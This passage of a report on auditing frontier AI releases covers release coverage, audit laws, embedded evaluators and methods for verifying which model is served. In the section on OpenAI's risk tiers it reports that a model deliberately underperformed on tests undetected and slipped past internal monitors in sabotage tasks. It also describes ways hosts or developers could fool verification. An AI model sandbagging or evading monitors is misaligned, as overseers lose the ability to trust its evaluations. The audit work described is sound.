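All six gaps are among the 20 changes to the system prompt, classifiers and routing, so coverage for that class is only 70%. The three prompt edits without records were released through the emergency route. The harmless trial changes described earlier exposed the same two weaknesses, and the audit shows that those weaknesses let untested versions reach real users.

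The auditor should ask for a written exception for each gap. If the policy lets staff evaluate an emergency edit within a day after release, the developer may have followed its policy even though users got an untested version. The auditor can report late records separately from missing ones, without counting them towards the 85%.

Release coverage also counts each version once, however many people used it. An emergency edit that was live for an afternoon would count as much as a routing change that was live for four months. The share of requests answered by versions without evaluation records would show how much the gaps affected users.

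### Checking that the serving log is complete

The 85% figure depends on the list of 40 versions being complete. If the release software writes the serving log, the log will miss any edit that staff make directly on the servers. The auditor can look for missing versions in several ways:

- If every entry in the request log includes the digest of the system that answered, the auditor can list all the digests that appear in a year. Any digest missing from the serving log belongs to an unlisted version.
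- Another team's records can show whether the request log is complete. Suppose customers paid for 10 million answers in March, but the request log contains only 9.9 million. The other 100,000 may have come from servers that the auditor doesn't know about.
- Each group of servers should have a known version for every hour of the year. An unexplained gap might hide a release.
- The auditor can send requests from ordinary accounts and look for them in the log. Small experiments are easy to miss this way. If the developer assigns 1% of accounts to an experiment at random, the auditor needs about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in it.

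None of these checks would catch a serving program that reports the wrong digest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors develop statistical signatures to check whether the deployed model is the one they examined. A signature might expose a swapped model but would probably miss a small edit to a system prompt.

The paper also recommends compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. If the company uses far more chips to answer requests than its serving log accounts for, it may be running a system that the auditor hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically difficult, and that less thorough audits will probably have to rely on the company's own statements about how it uses its chips.

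### How many releases to check

Auditors often check only a sample. Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* describes random sampling across the period as the usual way to test operating effectiveness.

Suppose the auditor draws ten of the 40 versions at random. The sample leaves out 30 versions, so the chance that it leaves out the first of the six gaps is 30/40. If it does, 29 of the remaining 39 versions are also outside the sample, so the chance that it leaves out the second gap is 29/39, and so on:

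30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36 × 25/35 ≈ 0.155

About 15% of the time, then, the auditor would find ten perfect releases and no sign of a problem. Larger samples do better, but a single gap is very hard to find:

| Versions checked | Chance of missing all six gaps | Chance of missing the gap if there is only one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 75% |
| 20 | 1% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.005% | 25% |
| 38 | 0 | 5% |
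| 40 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who suspected the smaller changes could draw all ten versions from those 20. The chance of missing all six gaps would fall to about 0.5%, but the sample would provide no evidence about new models or weight updates.

Sampling makes more sense for large populations. The developer's 34 complete sets contain 46,900 item results. Suppose the auditor regrades 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at the 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce 60 correct results in a row 5% of the time:

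(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

With 60 clean draws, as many as 2,300 of the 46,900 results could still be wrong. To lower that limit to 1% of the results, the auditor would need 299 clean draws, and to lower it to 0.1%, nearly 3,000.

A low error rate may be good enough for grading, but one missing record disproves the claim that every release was evaluated, and only a check of all 40 can confirm it. The auditor should therefore check every release wherever software can make the comparison quickly, as it can for digests, dates, item counts and verdicts. Sampling is for work that takes people or chips a long time, such as reading transcripts, regrading answers or repeating an evaluation. The auditor should pick those samples after the period ends, so that nobody at the developer knows in advance which releases will be chosen.

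### Laws on audits

Few laws require anyone to make this comparison. The main arrangements in late 2026 differ in whether they reach execution records, meaning the logs and evaluation records that show what ran, or only documents such as policies and published reports:

| Arrangement | Status | Does it reach execution records? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if somebody investigates |
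| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | An audit could, but neither law requires one |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from January 2028 | Probably, if the developer's policy promises the tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | It mainly requires documents |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | Mainly documents, though the regulator can ask for more |
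| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | The companies and their evaluators decide |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Started in October and November 2026 | They could, depending on access |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also protects whistleblowers, creates a way to report critical safety incidents, and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. These can reach $1 million per violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The Attorney General could presumably demand evaluation records in a lawsuit, but somebody would first have to suspect that an evaluation hadn't run. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework,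 and Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

California's two newer laws regulate auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 before they conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. These could include a release gate. The auditor must report whether the company followed its own safety protocols within the audit's scope, and must disclose any material gaps in evidence or access, such as a developer's refusal to hand over its serving log. However, the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company.

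Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit. A completed audit would be relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, which gives developers a modest reason to get one. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

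Illinois has gone further by requiring an annual independent audit of whether a large developer complied with the law, plus an assessment of its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published material. If the framework promises an evaluation for every release, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the serving log and the evaluation records. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report.

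The standard of compliance may be lenient. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor might accept 34 complete records out of 40 as substantial compliance. Publishing release coverage for each type of change would let readers judge for themselves.

A bigger weakness is that developers write the frameworks that auditors will check, so a developer that promises few evaluations can easily pass. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, much thinner than its voluntary policy, and argues that an auditor would probably find the company had followed it. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and the median was 18%. The wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had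 kept its commitments, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed only what the companies had written, so some may do more than they promise. But a legally required audit would have to rely on the same kind of wording.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The latter omission is important because an engineer who saw a model released without its evaluation might be the only person who could tell a regulator.

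Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission request additional information it needs to assess compliance. This could include execution records, but the Commission would have to ask for them.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In the September 2026 accord, AI companies pledged to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could therefore meet the pledge by partnering with an evaluator that tests its models thoroughly but never looks at its release records.

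Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

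Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such access is useful because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. A good claim to start with would be "Every version we served this year had a complete evaluation record", because a single release without one would disprove it.

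An evaluator with an employee's access could probably read the necessary logs, but may not have time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is a good objection to relying on a small team to read risk reviews and incident reports, but it applies less to reconciliation, since software can do most of the matching once the evaluators have the logs.

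### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are loose estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain:

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could learn about releases |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | How one system behaves in tests, and how the company describes its release process |
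| AAL-2 | Months, about $1 million or more | Whether release checklists, decision records and a sample of evaluations match the policy |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Whether staff follow the process, by monitoring deployments and reviewing decisions as they happen |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Whether the company is deliberately hiding systems or faking its logs |

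The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI (systems within about a year of the most capable) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 can't detect "gaps between documentation and actual practice". An evaluation that is documented but never run is such a gap, so an auditor needs at least AAL-2 to find out whether evaluations ran. The higher levels aren't feasible yet, but the paper suggested in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

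Even an AAL-2 audit may provide little evidence about a whole year of releases. In the paper's example, an AAL-2 auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". An auditor who checked one randomly chosen version at the invented developer would have an 85% chance of reaching that conclusion. AAL-2 auditors also assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Comparing every release with its records would remove the need for representative samples when checking release coverage, with little extra work.

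Brundage and colleagues warn about configuration drift, in which a change to system prompts, filters or routing makes an audit's findings out of date even though the model is the same. All six gaps at the invented developer involve such changes. The paper recommends that each certificate name the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it covers, and that it be downgraded automatically after a material change. For a developer that releases a new version every nine days, this could require very frequent reviews. A program that checks each new version against its evaluation records would help the auditor keep up, since it could immediately identify releases that need attention.

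### Independence, access and confidentiality

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

The new state laws rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest. Under AB 1405, auditors can't review their own work, and an audit firm can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked on the subject of the audit for the same company. In Illinois, the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law.

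Embedded evaluators have similar conflicts. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the joint business gives it an interest in Anthropic's success.

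Non-profits may also rely on the companies they examine. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. A company that can withdraw such resources has some power over the evaluator, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

Reconciling releases against evaluation records leaves auditors less room for leniency. Given the same logs and rules, two auditors should both find that 34 of 40 versions have a complete set of records. A lenient auditor would have to change the definition of a release or a complete record, and readers could see the change if the report printed its definitions.

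Auditors also need employees to speak freely, because staff may know about undocumented release routes. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, which would make an auditor's work harder.

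Brundage and colleagues recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable (an "adverse inference"). This is easy to apply to release coverage. If the developer won't show the record for a version, the auditor counts that version as having no record.

Confidentiality is a legitimate concern for some parts of an audit. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Transcripts of answers about pathogens are one example. For such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices.

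Release coverage requires much less sensitive information. The auditor mainly needs digests, dates, item counts and verdicts, which don't reveal a model's weights, its system prompt or the test questions. The timing of unannounced experiments might be useful to competitors, so the full list could stay with the auditor and the regulator. Accountants already make a similar distinction between SOC 2 reports, which are only for readers who know the system, and SOC for Cybersecurity reports, which are suitable for the general public. A developer could publish its release coverage for each type of change, with the auditor's name and definitions, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

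## What outsiders can check from public documents and the model's interface

Researchers, journalists and campaigners usually can't see a developer's serving log or evaluation records. They can check whether the developer's published documents include the results it promised to report. They can also send questions to a model and use the answers to test whether a company is serving the model it claims to.

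### Comparing releases with published results

An outsider can do a rough version of the auditor's reconciliation with public documents alone. They list the company's releases from its announcements, its changelogs and the list of models on its programming interface. For each release, they note what the company's safety framework promised at the time, then look for the published result. They should save a dated copy of every page, because companies edit them.

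The change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how easily this check can go wrong. OpenAI published the card on 3 September, then added an appendix on 22 September about two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another a week later about a set of always-on agents called dots. Someone who looked only for separate cards would wrongly report three as missing. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations, so copies of the card from launch day have the wrong scores.

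Readers can sometimes find partial runs too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting weaknesses in web applications, because it had trouble adapting the others to its systems. Item coverage was 85%, and the model scored 90%. If that score is an average over the 34 challenges, the score for all 40 could be from 76.5% to 91.5%. The gap mattered little here because OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cyber capability anyway. The card also discloses that two outside organizations, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final, representative version", so their results are not for the exact version released.

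Comparisons between models need similar care. In Astra's card, the scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. Test settings also matter. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August, it published new evaluations and said it ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and the capability tests at the highest.

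The document check's biggest weakness is that it covers only releases outsiders know about. At the invented developer, outsiders would probably notice the six new models and perhaps the 14 weight updates, all of which had complete evaluation records. The six releases without complete records were changes to the system prompt or routing, which the developer might never announce. An outsider could therefore check every release they knew of and find no gaps.

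### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It uses tiers from one to three to describe how dangerous a model's capabilities are.

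Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for its three major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The complaint focuses on loss of control, a risk OpenAI had been warning about.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had rated all three releases under the older framework, but The Midas Project objects that this framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

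The system cards support the factual part of the accusation. Neither the opening overview of Astra's card nor its change log up to 29 September mentions a tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces its models with ratings from the Preparedness Framework. But a reader can work out some of the tiers, because OpenAI defines them in nearly the same words as those ratings:

| Category | What OpenAI published | Tier a reader could infer |
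|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | GPT-5.6 treated as "High", Astra as "Critical" | 2 for GPT-5.6, 3 for Astra |
| CBRN | GPT-5.6 treated as "High" for biological and chemical risk | Probably 2 for GPT-5.6 |
| Harmful manipulation | A description of its approach as "exploratory" | None, because the framework doesn't define any |
| Loss of control | GPT-5.6 below "High" for AI self-improvement; tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring | Unclear |

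The third row weakens the accusation, since OpenAI can't publish a tier that it never defined. OpenAI also doesn't explicitly promise in the framework to publish the tiers. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model, and it commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from this risk, so an estimate should exist for each model the framework covers, and some details of it should be public. Astra's card reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Tier 2 describes a model that can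 "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A reader can't tell whether Astra's results meet that standard, so it would have been informative to include the tier.

None of this shows that OpenAI failed to run an evaluation. According to the framework, the company documents its results in a Safety and Security Model Report. It may have assigned tiers there without repeating them in the system cards, decided that its Preparedness ratings were enough, or never assigned the tiers at all. The public documents don't show which of these happened.

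A missing result is generally fairly weak evidence of a missing evaluation, but the evidence is stronger when a company publishes its results more consistently. Suppose a company has to run 1,000 evaluations, runs 950 and publishes 90% of those results, or 855. An outsider would find 145 results missing, but the company would have run 95 of those evaluations, so only about a third of the missing results would be failures to test. If it published 99% of its results, the share would rise to about 84%.

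An earlier dispute, over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, was about safeguards rather than missing results. The Midas Project argued that the model's "High" cyber rating required specific protections against misalignment, which OpenAI didn't appear to have in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" but said it needed the protections only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and it believed this model couldn't. Because OpenAI had published the rating, the two sides could argue about what it required.

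California has since sued OpenAI, but reportedly on different grounds. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the lawsuit, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit focuses on the attack on Hugging Face. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

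In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI over incidents involving its models and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A similar demand for the tier assessments could show whether they exist. The Midas Project's check can't show this, but it identifies a specific document for an investigator to request.

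### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Even if a developer publishes every promised result, outsiders need to know whether the results apply to the model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how well they can tell from public information. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers, with fewer questions, seven companies that host other developers' models.

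The main scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether customers can request a version that won't change, and whether the company repeats its safety evaluations after an update. One person scored all the companies and supported each score with a quotation, a link and a date, making more than 270 entries. When a page had changed, that person used copies saved by the Internet Archive. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but didn't score the companies independently. If no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting that result.

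The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual questions are more useful than the totals:

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Names that identify a model's version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the exact versions that general names point to | 2 |
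| A safety report that names the fixed version tested | 1 |
| Public information that links an answer from the interface to the evaluation of the version that gave it | 0 |

The zero in the last row applies even to Anthropic, the one company that names a fixed version. Replies to customers usually include a version name, but the company supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name are the ones in the safety report.

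Chatbots are even harder to check. Of the seven companies that offer both a chatbot and a comparable programming interface, none discloses which dated version the chatbot runs. Someone who evaluates a model through the programming interface therefore cannot tell whether the results apply to the chatbot. Eight of the nine companies publish a changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it.

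Which models appear to be in service also depends on whose list an outsider checks. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An outsider who checked only Anthropic's list would count the model as retired while other companies' customers were still using it.

The hosting company Replicate labels deployed models with digests, which shows that outsiders could get better information. Abraham and Bucknall argue that no fundamental technical limit prevents closed providers from exposing such links. Replicate's example makes their argument convincing for identifying versions, though outsiders would still have to trust the company to report the right digest.

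The scorecard had only one scorer, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. Meta limited access to its interface for part of the study, so the researchers had to rely on its documentation. The results describe one period, and companies may have changed their practices since. More importantly, the scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company could keep excellent internal records and still score zero on the last row. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct.

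### Contracts that limit testing

Outsiders who try to fill these gaps with their own tests may breach the terms of service of six of the nine companies. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score on the scorecard once the researchers excluded questions that didn't apply, prohibits using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to compete with them, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, also bans benchmarking.

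Counting all six together probably overstates the problem. A university team that measures refusals isn't obviously building a competing product, so it has less to fear from a competition clause than from Cohere's outright ban. But competition clauses still pose a risk to some testers. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

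Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. They should notify the company only after testing, because a company that knew in advance could treat their accounts differently.

### Testing whether an interface serves a particular model

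Statistical tests can provide evidence about the served model without the company's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a method for checking whether a hosting company is serving the model it advertises. The tester sends a set of prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and collects a sample of answers from each. The test compares how often each kind of answer appears in the two samples, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

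The method uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a rule *k* that scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the reference, and *z* and *z*′ are two from the interface, then:

MMD² = average of k(*y*, *y*′) + average of k(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average of k(*y*, *z*)

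If both sources run the same model with the same settings, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. A positive result means answers from the same source resemble each other more, on average, than answers from different sources do.

In an example where a prompt has only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference returns "yes" 70% of the time, and the interface returns it 50% of the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the interface match with probability 0.50, as does a pair with one answer from each. MMD² is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

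Samples vary by chance, so the tester also needs to know how large the statistic could be if the models were the same. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the tester reports a mismatch. If the models are the same, the tester will still wrongly report a mismatch about 5% of the time.

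Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had altered in several ways, including quantization and fine-tuning. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. If all 31 services had matched the released weights, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two mismatches on average, so most of the 11 are probably real. However, the test can't identify the cause, which could be quantization, a different setting or a software fault.

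A result of "no mismatch" is weaker evidence. At 77.4% power, the test would miss a real difference about 23% of the time, and much more often if the company changes only some of the answers. In the yes-or-no example, the tester needs about 93 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the host sends only 10% of requests to the other model and the rest to the right one, the interface would return yes 68% of the time and MMD² would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008. The tester would then need about 8,400 answers from each source for the same chance of detection.

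The statistic shrinks with the square of the share of requests affected. If 0.8% of requests went to the other model, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, the tester would need about 1.3 million answers from each source. Real tests need fewer answers because longer answers contain more information than a yes or no, but a small share of substituted requests still raises the number needed by the same factor.

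*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of detecting a substituted model. It finds that methods relying only on the text of answers have difficulty detecting subtle changes, such as quantization, and random substitution on some requests. A host can also recognize known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each token works better, but many interfaces don't provide them.

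The choice of prompts matters even when the company is honest. The invented developer's edit from "weapons" to "illegal weapons" would change some answers about weapons and almost nothing else. A tester who asked only for summaries of encyclopedia articles would find no difference, however many answers they collected. To check a safety evaluation, the tester should include borderline harmful requests, but these are the most likely to get an account suspended.

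For most of the leading commercial models, the bigger obstacle is that outsiders have no trusted answers to compare with the ones they get from the interface. Anyone can download Llama's weights and generate trusted answers, but outsiders have no copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal an unannounced change but can't show whether the developer evaluated either version.

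An independent evaluator with access before release could help check whether the released model is the one that was evaluated. The evaluator would save several thousand answers from the version in the evaluation record, then send the same prompts from ordinary accounts after release and compare the answers. The prompts would have to stay secret, and both rounds would need the same system prompt, safeguards and sampling settings. A match would make it unlikely that the developer had released a substantially different model, but it wouldn't rule out a small edit or a change that affected only a few users.

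## Proving an evaluation run with secure hardware and cryptography

A developer could prove to outsiders that a stated evaluation ran on a stated model and produced the published score, which would be much better evidence than a comparison of answers. An ordinary signed attestation isn't enough, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false score. Publishing the weights and the questions would let anyone repeat the run, but the weights are valuable, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its next model on them. With either secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, a developer can show that a run was genuine without publishing the weights or the questions.

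### Running the evaluation inside an enclave

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read what it is processing. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a digest, called a measurement, of the software being loaded. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the signature and certificate to check that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software.

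Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation procedure around such enclaves:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program.
2. A new enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the new public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check this statement. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the questions and scoring program, all encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
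4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their digests and runs the evaluation in a sandbox, which keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the enclave.
5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, questions and scoring program to one overall score. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights.

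Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge (MMLU), summarizing and toxic answers (ToxicChat). These enclaves can't use a GPU and have limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight:

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
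|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

From the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running a language model without a GPU; the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. At these speeds, 1,600 answers of 200 tokens each would take two days in the enclave and 26 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

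They also suggest auditing a compressed copy when the full model doesn't fit in an enclave. One enclave makes the copy and signs a statement that links the copy's digest to the original's and documents how the copy was made. However, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one. The two runs also differed in the length of text the model could handle, so compression may not explain the whole gap, but an audit of a copy could still understate a dangerous ability.

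### Weak points of secure hardware

A verifier has to trust the company that makes the hardware, which for the prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which statement to believe. But a single broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

Enclaves mainly protect customers from a cloud company, but in a safety evaluation the developer may want to cheat. Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways, including by tampering with memory modules, and a developer that evaluates models in its own data centre has the physical access to try this.

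The measurement also leaves out anything the enclave loads afterward. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in one enclave-based AI service, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code without changing the digest. A safety evaluation would have the same weakness if the enclave loaded the system prompt or the limit on test items from an unmeasured file.

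### Google DeepMind's pilot

Google DeepMind has tried GPU enclaves with outside evaluators. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash-Lite model that hid the weights from the two evaluators and the questions from Google. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

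In the pilot described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the model ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, ran code only after both sides had approved it. The paper cites an NVIDIA estimate that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but doesn't report a measurement from the pilot.

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect some of the secret code that runs Gemini. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, so they can't independently confirm which software its digest represents. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation, even though Google owned the model under test.

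The pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model, but not how safe the model was, because the paper gives no scores. The pilot also wasn't a release test, because Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from 13 months earlier.

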